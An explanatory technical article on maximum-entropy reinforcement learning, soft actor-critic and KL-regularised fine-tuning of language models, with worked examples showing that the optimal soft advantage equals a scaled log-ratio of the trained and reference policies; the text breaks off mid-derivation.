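# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, KL-regularised policy optimisation, and the advantage as a log-ratio of policies

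## Background: policies, values, entropy and KL divergence

In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action under the optimal policy is proportional to the logarithm of the action's probability under that policy divided by its probability under a reference policy. Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error from numerical rewards, and a policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. An action's advantage is how much it gains over what the policy could expect in the same situation. KL regularisation subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from a fixed reference policy.

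The result matters because how good each action is, by the standard of the training objective, can be computed from the trained policy and its reference. A developer who has fine-tuned a language model in this way usually still has the model from before the training, and both models assign a probability to every possible next word. If the training reached its optimum, which is doubtful in practice, comparing the two probabilities gives a score for each word without a separately trained evaluator. The mathematics comes from older work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to stay random as well as to earn reward.

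### States, rewards and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where one example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery level, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, to recharge. A transition is the move from one state to the next, and it can be random. For example, a search that starts with a high battery leaves it high with some probability and low otherwise. The reward is a number that follows each action. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

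A state is Markov if, given the state and the action, earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next.

A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds 0.729 to the return. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. One of the textbook's exercises describes a robot that gets a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot shows no sign of improving, because every escape gives the same return however long it takes.

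Two expected returns do most of the work in what follows. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when π chooses every action. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the first action is a and π chooses all the later ones. Their difference is the advantage:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

Suppose that in some state a policy goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and that the action values are 10 for left and 9 for right. The state's value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. Subtracting this from the action values gives an advantage of 0.2 for left and −0.8 for right. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages average to 0.16 − 0.16 = 0. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this average is always zero, because V^π(s) is itself the average of Q^π(s,a) under π.

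Maximising reward alone does not require a random policy. Murphy cites the standard theorem that every finite Markov decision process has at least one deterministic optimal policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. Such a policy gives zero probability to both a slightly worse action and a disastrous one, so its probabilities don't show how much worse each action is. For the probabilities to carry that information, the objective needs a term besides reward, and the two usual additions are entropy and KL divergence.

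### Entropy, KL divergence and the softmax

Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state. It is the expected value of minus the log-probability of the chosen action:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With natural logarithms, the policy that goes left with probability 0.8 has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two actions, and a policy that always goes left has an entropy of zero.

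KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the same actions. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities, with the expectation taken under π:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

Let the reference be the fair coin flip. The log-ratio for left is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 and for right it is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916. Their average under π is the KL divergence, 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. A single log-ratio can have either sign, but the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

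The advantage in the central result is the soft optimal advantage, which is computed from values with the penalty for leaving the reference subtracted. It cannot be the ordinary advantage A^π, because A^π averages to exactly zero under π, while the log-ratio of π to the reference has a positive average under π whenever the two policies differ.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions in the example changes 0.193 to 0.223, and the gap grows as the policy becomes more lopsided. For a policy that goes left 99% of the time, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.64 and KL(π_ref‖π) is 1.61. The two distributions differ most on going right, which the reference does half the time, 50 times as often as the policy. Averaging under the reference gives that difference a weight of one half, compared with one hundredth when averaging under the policy.

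When one of the distributions is a policy in training, KL(π‖π_ref), which puts that policy first, is called reverse KL, and the direction that puts it second is called forward KL. Murphy describes forward KL as "mode covering", in contrast to "mode seeking". A policy fitted by forward KL has to spread itself over everything the other distribution does, whereas one fitted by reverse KL can settle on a part of it. KL-regularised training uses reverse KL as its penalty. The penalty becomes infinite if the policy takes an action to which the reference gives probability zero, but stays modest if the policy drops an action to which the reference gives high probability. In the coin-flip example, the penalty is only 0.693 if the policy never chooses right.

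Language models get their probabilities from a function called the softmax. The network computes a score z for every action, known as a logit, and the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum:

π(a|s) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Logits of 1.386 for left and 0 for right give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Logits of 6.386 and 5 give the same probabilities, because a constant added to every logit cancels in the division. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which reads a language model's logits as action values, calls this constant a free parameter, because the probabilities determine only the differences between logits, not their overall level. The softmax never returns zero, so every action has a finite log-ratio, provided that both policies use a softmax over the same actions.

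### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it is easy to describe as a decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. The policy is the softmax output the model already computes, so training needs no second network to choose actions.

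*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state at step t as the prompt x together with the tokens generated before that step, and the action as the token y_t. The next state is the current state with y_t appended. The process stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or, in *Hista and Numca* (2026), when the text reaches a maximum length. Because the state contains the whole text so far, it satisfies the Markov condition.

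Rewards in this process are usually sparse, with every token receiving zero except the last, which receives the reward for the whole response. That reward might be a score from a model of human preferences, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Responses are finite, so discounting is unnecessary and γ is 1. With the 1-or-0 reward, V^π(s) is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer when it continues from the text s. A token that raises this probability from 0.60 to 0.75 has an advantage of 0.15, even though its own reward is zero.

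The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a response between two models is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. One can also treat the whole response as a single action taken in answer to the prompt, a setup called a contextual bandit. Rafailov and colleagues observe that much work on language models mixes the two descriptions, learning a reward for whole responses but optimising it token by token.

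A model that samples its tokens may answer the same prompt differently each time. This randomness comes from the policy. The transition is deterministic, since only one next state is possible once the model has chosen a token. *Agent-R1* (2025), which presents a framework for training agents, writes the transition as a probability of 1 for the old text plus the new token and 0 for everything else. It describes this formula as adequate for a single response but too restrictive when a model interacts with an environment over several rounds.

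A model that calls tools or talks with a user receives text that it did not write. In *MUA-RL* (2025), a method for training customer-facing agents, an episode interleaves the agent's tool calls and messages with database outputs and the user's replies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists the time, file contents, web observations and API responses (answers from other software) among the possible parts of an agent's state. The agent's last token alone does not determine any of these. A search engine may return different pages tomorrow, and two users may answer the same question differently. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) therefore replaces the deterministic transition of ordinary fine-tuning with a probability distribution over next states. Murphy adds that actions in such settings may be irreversible, which matters for methods that estimate a value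 by returning to the same state and trying again.

An environment with several rounds of interaction can still be deterministic. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on text adventure games whose transitions it treats as deterministic. For example, going south from a given room always leads to the same garden. But the agent sees only a partial description of the game's state, so it may be unable to predict the next observation from the text it has.

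### Policy gradients and notation

Most reinforcement learning on language models adjusts the policy by a policy gradient. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and R(x,y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The oldest method of this family, REINFORCE, follows the gradient of the expected reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[R(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

The training program samples responses, scores them, and shifts the parameters to make each one more probable in proportion to its reward.

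This estimate is noisy. With rewards of 10 for left and 9 for right, every sample pushes up the probability of the action it contains, and the better action gains probability only on average over many samples. Han and Hu show that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, because the average of ∇log π_θ under π_θ is zero. Doing so can reduce the noise considerably. In the example, subtracting the state's value of 9.8 gives weights of 0.2 and −0.8, which are the advantages. For a language model, the value of every partial text is hard to estimate, so a common substitute is the average reward of the model's other responses to the same prompt.

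A policy gradient thus uses advantage estimates to produce a policy, whereas the central result recovers advantages from a finished policy.

In the rest of the text, π is the policy being trained, written π_θ where the parameters matter, and π* is the optimal policy for the given objective. The reference policy π_ref is fixed. For a language model, it is often the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and before any reinforcement learning. Many algorithms also divide π_θ by the policy that generated the latest batch of samples, which is distinct from π_ref and changes during training.

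The positive coefficient β multiplies the KL divergence from π_ref, or the entropy bonus where there is no reference. The KL-regularised objective is the expected total reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. A log-ratio has no unit, and multiplying it by β converts it into units of reward. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio of 0.470 from the example above corresponds to 0.047 of reward. Older papers often write α for this coefficient and call it the temperature. "Temperature" also means the number by which a text generator divides its logits before the softmax, which a user can change after training.

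## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, from Ziebart to Haarnoja

The entropy term entered reinforcement learning through attempts to explain recorded behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to recover the reward function behind someone's observed actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used this approach in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn from GPS records what taxi drivers care about when they pick a route.

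### The least committed explanation of behaviour

The problem has no unique solution. A reward of zero for every route makes all routes equally good, so it is consistent with anything a driver does. Many other, more sensible reward functions also fit the same record. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had proposed matching features instead. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, then routes with the same average feature totals as the drivers' routes earn the same average reward, whatever the drivers' true weights are. But many distributions over routes have the same average totals, and the 2004 method had no rule for picking one.

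Ziebart and colleagues picked one by the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes applied to statistical mechanics in 1957. Of all the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, since any other would add a preference that the data do not support. When each action has a certain outcome, the result is

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z

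where ζ is a route, f(ζ) its feature totals, w the reward weights, and Z the sum over all routes that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e. A driver who takes the second-best route therefore doesn't contradict the model. To fit w, the program compares the drivers' average feature totals with the model's and shifts the weights to close the gap. In the deterministic case this search cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

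The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The researchers split the data into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The states were the road network's segments, numbering over 300,000, and the actions were the 900,000 transitions at intersections.

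On average, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, and in 53.0% of the test trips the overlap was at least 90%. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4% and 43.1%. The best competing method reached 77.7% and 50.8%, and the gain over it was statistically significant but small. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues reported 82.6% and 61.0% in a follow-up, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, after adding the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion.

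At each junction, the competing method gives each road a probability proportional to the exponential of the best reward obtainable after taking it. The 2008 paper illustrates the weakness of this with three equally good routes from A to B. Route 3 leaves A by its own road, while routes 1 and 2 share a first road and split later. The two roads out of A are equally good, so the junction-by-junction method gives each 50%, and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The maximum-entropy distribution gives every route a third.

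### Causal entropy

Transitions are random when an action's outcome is uncertain, as when a gust might push a helicopter off course. The 2008 paper handled random transitions with an approximation that assumed the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced the approximation with an exact treatment.

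The difficulty lies in what the entropy of the actions is conditional on. Ordinary conditional entropy takes the whole sequence of states as given, including states that come after the action in question. A pilot doesn't have that information. Causal entropy conditions each action only on what has happened so far:

H(A‖S) = Σₜ E[−log π(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

Without this restriction, the model treats lucky outcomes partly as if the agent had chosen them.

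The paper's first theorem gives the policy that maximises causal entropy while matching the features, together with a recursion for computing it. Written with values, and with r for the weighted sum of features, it is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]
V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)
π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state. The paper calls the log-sum-exp in the second line a "softmax", but in work on language models the word usually means the normalised exponentials in the third. Replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum turns the recursion into value iteration, Richard Bellman's 1957 method for finding an optimal policy.

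A further theorem supports choosing this policy over others that match the features. The policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any predictor that uses only what has happened so far, where log-loss is the penalty for giving low probability to the action that occurs. In a test, three simulated agents chased and evaded one another on a four-by-four grid, where moves sometimes failed. Across six versions of the game, the causal model predicted the agents' actions consistently better than a model that used ordinary conditional entropy and averaged over future states. Ziebart's thesis of the same year, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), also applied the principle to pedestrians, using weeks of data on indoor movement.

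### Rewarding entropy at every step

These equations also work in the other direction. Someone who already has a reward function can use them to compute a policy. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this by adding β times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + β H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Many policy-gradient programs use a similar-looking entropy term. They compute advantages from the reward alone, then add β times the entropy at the current step to the quantity each update increases. This keeps the policy random in the states it visits, but has no direct effect on which states it steers towards. Under the full objective, an action also gets credit for leading to states where the policy can be random later without losing much reward. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, call the distinction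 crucial, because only the full objective maximises the entropy of the whole trajectory.

With the three routes from A to B, an entropy bonus for just the current step makes the policy split evenly between the two roads at A. The routes then have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the entropy of that distribution is 1.04. The full objective also includes the entropy of the second choice, on the shared road, so each route has a probability of one third and the entropy rises to log 3, or 1.10.

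### The soft Bellman recursion

To derive the optimal policy, consider a single state and suppose that the action values Q(s,a) are already available. The policy has to maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s)]

Let Z(s) = Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β), and let p(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s). Then Q(s,a) = β log p(a|s) + β log Z(s), and putting this into the sum turns it into

β log Z(s) − β KL(π‖p)

The policy affects only the second term. The KL divergence is lowest, at zero, when π equals p, so the best policy is p and the best achievable value is β log Z(s). Repeating the argument backwards from the last step gives

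Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)]
V*(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q*(s,a)/β)
π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β)

The first two lines are the soft Bellman recursion. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same first line, but its second line takes the maximum of Q* over actions. If the process has no last step, a discount factor below 1 makes repeated updates converge to the same solution.

The third line rearranges to Q* − V* = β log π*, so an action's soft optimal advantage equals β times its log-probability. This is the earliest form of the central result, with no reference policy.

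If the action values are 10 for left and 9 for right, and β = 1, the soft value is log(e¹⁰ + e⁹) = 10.31 and the policy goes left with probability 0.73. Always going left would yield a value of 10. The mixed policy gives up 0.27 in expected reward but gains 0.58 in entropy.

In the three-route example, suppose each route has total reward R. The road that belongs only to route 3 has soft value R. The shared road has soft value R + β log 2, because two equally good options follow it. Dividing these values by β and exponentiating gives odds of two to one in favour of the shared road, so each route has probability one third.

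As β goes to zero, the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum and the policy approaches an ordinary optimal one. At β = 0.1, the policy in the example with action values of 10 and 9 goes left more than 99.99% of the time. As β goes to infinity, the reward stops affecting the policy. At β = 10, the same policy goes left only 52% of the time. The policy can still favour some actions in this limit, because future entropy grows along with β. In the three-route example, the odds at A are two to one for every β. The limit is a uniform policy when every state has the same number of actions and no action ends the process early. With a very large β, a language model would pick tokens almost at random, which is one reason why fine-tuning uses a KL penalty towards a reference model instead of an entropy bonus.

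### Control theory and probabilistic inference

Control theorists reached related equations at about the same time. As Haarnoja and colleagues recount, Hilbert Kappen's path integral control (2005) concerns maximum-entropy policies in continuous time, and Emanuel Todorov's linearly solvable decision processes (2007) have exact solutions in discrete state spaces. The linearity is easy to see when transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. Exponentiating the soft Bellman recursion then gives

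exp(V*(s)/β) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a)/β) exp(V*(s′)/β)

These equations are linear in the unknowns exp(V*/β), whereas the ordinary Bellman equation is nonlinear because it contains a maximum. Todorov also showed that when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the mean of the maximum-entropy policy is exactly the optimal deterministic policy, so the entropy term only adds noise around the optimal action.

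*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) treats the subject as a problem in conditional probability. Each step has a yes-or-no label, "optimal", whose probability of being yes is proportional to exp(r/β), and the problem is to find which actions are probable given that every label is yes. The answer is exactly the maximum-entropy policy when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random, that policy is an approximate answer, obtained by variational inference.

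This framing leaves out the fact that the agent usually starts without knowing how its environment works. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents a modified framework that also treats the statistical problem of learning about an unknown system. An entropy bonus alone does not address this problem, because it makes a policy equally random in familiar and unfamiliar states if their action values are the same.

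### Soft Q-learning

Before 2017, methods for finding maximum-entropy policies mostly relied on tables of values or on simple distributions such as a Gaussian. Haarnoja and colleagues used neural networks to solve the soft Bellman recursion for simulated robots with continuous actions. Continuous actions turn the recursion's sum over actions into an integral that generally can't be solved exactly. They also make it difficult to sample an action from the distribution proportional to exp(Q/β), even when Q is known.

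Their algorithm, soft Q-learning, trains a second network that turns random noise into actions. The robot acts, and the program stores each state, action, reward and next state in a buffer. It then draws old transitions from the buffer and estimates the soft value of each next state from a set of sampled actions, weighting each action by the inverse of its sampling probability. Next it moves its estimate of Q towards r + γV. Finally it updates the sampling network using Stein variational gradient descent, which pushes sampled actions towards higher Q and away from each other, so that they cover all the regions where Q is high.

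The experiments compared soft Q-learning with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), whose policy always outputs the same action in a given state. On a plane with four equally good goals, soft Q-learning learned to reach all four, while DDPG learned to reach only one, at random. A simulated snake earned reward for swimming in either direction, with a large bonus beyond a finish line on one side. It ended up swimming toward the finish line in every soft Q-learning run and in 80% of the DDPG runs. In a maze where one of two similar passages was blocked, soft Q-learning had a success rate of 100% and DDPG had 60%. A four-legged robot that had first learned to run in random directions with soft Q-learning adapted to new hallways faster than DDPG learned them from scratch.

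### Soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning converges to the right policy only if its sampling network is accurate. *Soft Actor-Critic* (SAC; Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) avoided this dependence by estimating the value of the current policy instead of the optimal one. SAC alternates between two steps.

The first is soft policy evaluation. For a fixed policy π, the program repeats the updates

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]
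V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s)], with a drawn from π

until Q settles. The average over the policy's own actions takes the place of the log-sum-exp, so a single sampled action is enough to estimate V without bias.

The second step is policy improvement. The ideal new policy would be proportional to exp(Q/β), but a practical policy has to come from some tractable family, usually Gaussians. SAC chooses the member of that family with the smallest KL divergence to the ideal:

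π_new = argmin KL( π′(·|s) ‖ exp(Q(s,·)/β) / Z(s) )

The normaliser Z(s) doesn't depend on π′, so the algorithm never has to compute it. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the new policy's soft action value is at least as high as the old one's for every state and action, and that alternating the two steps converges to the best policy in the family. The proof assumes a finite set of actions and exact tables of values. The practical algorithm handles continuous actions and uses neural networks, which it updates with small gradient steps instead of running each of the two steps to completion. It also trains two Q networks and uses the lower of their estimates, because training the policy against a single network would favour actions whose values that network overestimates.

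Restricting the policy to a Gaussian family can lose the variety that soft Q-learning achieved on the four-goal task. The improvement step uses reverse KL, so when several separate actions are good, a Gaussian policy tends to settle on one of them. The identity Q* − V* = β log π* also requires the unrestricted optimum. A Gaussian's log-density is quadratic in the action, so β log π can't equal the advantage when Q has another shape.

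The first version was sensitive to β. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so every task needed its own setting. When the rewards were too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform and learned little. When they were too large, it became almost deterministic early on and got stuck. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, let the user specify a minimum average entropy H̄ instead. The algorithm then adjusts β by gradient descent on

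J(β) = E[−β log π(a|s) − β H̄]

The slope of this expression in β is the policy's entropy minus the target. β falls when the entropy is above the target and rises when it is below. The constraint applies to the average entropy over states, so the policy can be precise in one state and random in another.

### Results and later use

The 2018 benchmark used simulated robots from OpenAI's Gym suite and a humanoid with 21 action dimensions. Haarnoja and colleagues ran each algorithm with five random seeds. SAC performed about as well as its competitors on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones it learned faster and reached higher final returns than DDPG, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update moves the policy) and soft Q-learning. DDPG made no progress on the four-legged Ant or on either of the two humanoids. A deterministic variant of SAC was much less consistent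 across seeds on the 21-dimensional humanoid, which suggests that the entropy term contributed to stability, though the variant also differed in a few other details.

Haarnoja and colleagues also trained a real four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk on flat ground in about two hours. The robot then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down steps without further training. They credit entropy maximisation for this, but the experiment did not include a policy trained without it for comparison.

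SAC remains in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter presenting it as a compromise between PPO, which is robust but needs many samples, and deterministic methods such as DDPG, which need fewer samples but are less robust. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) applies SAC with automatic tuning to a simulated underwater robot that follows a pipeline. The target entropy is −1.8, since the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative (a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.1 has an entropy of −2.3). The program keeps β from falling below 0.018, so the entropy bonus never vanishes. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) starts from the same evaluation and projection steps as SAC, but uses a more flexible policy that generates an action in a single step.

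### Where entropy helps and where it misleads

The best evidence that entropy aids exploration comes from tasks with several plausible routes, such as the snake and the maze, where a deterministic learner may settle on one route before finding the larger reward. The claim that entropy improves robustness also has theoretical support, since Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved in 2021 that maximum-entropy policies solve certain control problems in which the environment may differ from the one in training.

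Yet many roboticists prefer PPO. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) trace part of the reason to the maximum-entropy objective. In their toy example, actions are numbers between −1 and 1. From the starting state, half of the actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the action range gives a reward of 1 and the rest gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

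An agent that maximised reward alone would go to the good state and act precisely. With β = 1, and ignoring a slight discount, the soft value of the good state is 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61, because the policy must stay within an interval of width 0.2. The soft value of the bad state, where the policy can use the full range, is −1 + log 2 = −0.31. The optimal maximum-entropy policy therefore goes to the bad state about 58% of the time. In the experiment, SAC's Gaussian policy centred on the wrong half of the range, while PPO found the right one. The maximum-entropy policy's log-probabilities still measure the soft advantage correctly, but the action with the higher log-probability leads to less reward.

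Zhang and colleagues prove that one can add a trap like this to any problem with continuous actions, and that it can make the maximum-entropy policy arbitrarily bad without changing the ordinary optimal policy. The trap depends on β, though, and in the toy example any β below about 0.87 would make the good state preferable again. The theorem rules out a β that is safe for every problem, but a given problem may well have a safe one.

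Their experiments suggest that such traps also occur in tasks that weren't designed to contain them. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics, and controlling a simulated four-legged robot. At critical moments in the first two tasks, only a narrow set of actions would have prevented failure, and the entropy available in later, worse states obscured the advantage of those actions. SAC did better than PPO on three other tasks, including the one-legged Hopper, where a risky forward lean looked poor at first but led to higher rewards later. When Zhang and colleagues changed SAC to ignore entropy wherever it distorted the action values too much, performance improved on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. They don't offer this as a practical algorithm, since measuring the distortion is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

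A separate problem arises in tasks that end when the agent succeeds. The policy receives an entropy bonus at every step, so prolonging the episode by wandering can give a higher return than finishing. Choe and Kim tried to control this in *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (2025) by estimating future reward and future entropy separately, each with its own discount factor. When the entropy discount factor is zero, their method reduces to the usual bonus on the current step. Raising it gives more weight to entropy at later steps.

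They tested this on a small grid where the shortest path to the goal takes 10 steps. The table gives the average number of steps the trained policies took.

| β | Entropy added to the reward | Separate estimate, entropy discount 0.99 | Separate estimate, entropy discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 10.03 | 10.15 | 10.07 |
| 0.003 | 147.58 | 10.85 | 10.65 |
| 0.004 | 205.59 | 252.20 | 11.84 |

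When the entropy was simply added to the reward, raising β from 0.002 to 0.003 turned an almost deterministic policy into one that wandered. Separate estimation helped, but at β = 0.004 only the lower entropy discount prevented wandering.

Choe and Kim also trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on 100 unseen levels. Their method averaged a normalised score of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for PPO with an ordinary entropy bonus and 0.11 for a version of SAC adapted to discrete actions. They had tuned their method's extra settings on three of the 16 games, which may account for part of the lead. The higher of their two values of β gave similar or worse scores on the training levels but better scores on the unseen ones, as one would expect if entropy makes policies more robust. On simulated robots, where episodes don't end with success, the gains over PPO were modest.

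## Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty to a reference policy

Fine-tuning usually starts from a language model that already writes fluent text, and an entropy bonus does nothing to keep it fluent. Entropy depends only on how spread out the probabilities are, so it stays the same if a sensible word and a nonsensical one swap probabilities. A KL penalty towards the starting model compares each word's probability under the two models, so the swap would change the penalty.

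### From entropy to KL divergence

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

−KL(π‖π_ref) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) + Σₐ π(a|s) log π_ref(a|s)

The first sum, with its minus sign, is the policy's entropy. The second is the expected log-probability of the policy's actions under the reference. A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus a term that favours actions that have high probability under the reference.

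If the reference is uniform over N actions, the second term is −log N for every policy. The policy that goes left with probability 0.8 has an entropy of 0.500. Subtracting log 2, or 0.693, leaves −0.193, which is minus its KL divergence from the uniform reference over two actions. Penalising KL divergence from a uniform reference is therefore the same as adding the entropy bonus and subtracting a constant β log N at each step.

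If the reference is not uniform, the second term, the expected log-probability under the reference, depends on the policy. Suppose the reference is almost certain of the next word and gives a garbled token a probability of one in a million. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the two has an entropy of 0.69, so an entropy bonus would add 0.69β to its objective. Its expected log-probability under the reference is half of log(10⁻⁶), or −6.9. The KL divergence is therefore 6.9 − 0.69, or about 6.2, and the KL penalty subtracts 6.2β from the objective.

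Some training objectives include both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one model to insert errors into correct solutions and another to detect them. Each model's objective has a KL penalty towards that model's starting point and a separate entropy bonus.

### Responses of different lengths

The constant β log N affects how policies compare only when they take different numbers of steps. A language model's policy determines when a response ends, and over T tokens the constants add up to βT log N. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log N is 10.8, so an entropy bonus can add up to 10.8β to the return for each extra token. The bonus is largest for a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random. At β = 0.001, a hundred tokens of random text would add 1.08, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer.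 The agents in Choe and Kim's grid had the same incentive to wander instead of reaching the goal.

A KL penalty never rewards longer outputs. KL divergence is never negative, so an extra token increases the penalty on average, or leaves it unchanged where the policy matches the reference.

The difference also appears in whole responses, because a reference that is uniform over tokens is far from uniform over responses of different lengths. It gives any particular response of T tokens a probability of 1/N^T, so each further token makes the response 50,000 times less probable. The expected log-probability under the reference therefore penalises length, and this penalty exactly offsets the largest possible entropy bonus.

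### Preference training with entropy alone

Dividing the entropy bonus by the length of the response removes most of the incentive to ramble. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) tests whether this length-normalised bonus can replace the reference penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model on rewards from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia language models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to write summaries, and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with the dataset's reference summaries.

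KL-regularised training works well for the smaller model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With an entropy bonus instead, every coefficient tested at that rate led to overoptimisation, in which the policy exploited errors in the reward model and its summaries got worse. At a tenth of that rate, the well-behaved runs won about 50–55% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. But a run with no entropy bonus won about 50%, so the bonus probably contributed little. None of the runs with the larger model beat its starting point, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, though with a KL penalty it did well at a rate 20 times higher.

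The entropy bonus rose in the runs that failed and declined in those that went well. One explanation is that reward models are least reliable on unusual text. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves towards text the reference policy rarely produces, which offsets inflated rewards there. An entropy bonus doesn't correct for these inflated rewards and can even reward the move. But the correlation doesn't prove that entropy caused the failures, since training without any regularisation is also prone to them.

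Çağatan and Akgün also tried tightening the limit on how far each update can move the policy, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't stop the larger model from overoptimising. Penalising entropy instead of rewarding it worked for the smaller model but was unstable for the larger one. Small changes in the KL penalty's coefficient β could turn a good run into an overoptimised one, and each model needed its own setting. The evidence comes from one dataset and two small models, but with a suitable β the KL penalty prevented overoptimisation in both, which adjusting entropy did not.

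### The optimal policy for a single decision

Treat the whole response y to a prompt as one action with reward r(y). The policy has to maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The solution follows the same steps as the entropy case. Let

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)
π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms in the second line gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J cancels the reference and leaves

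J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

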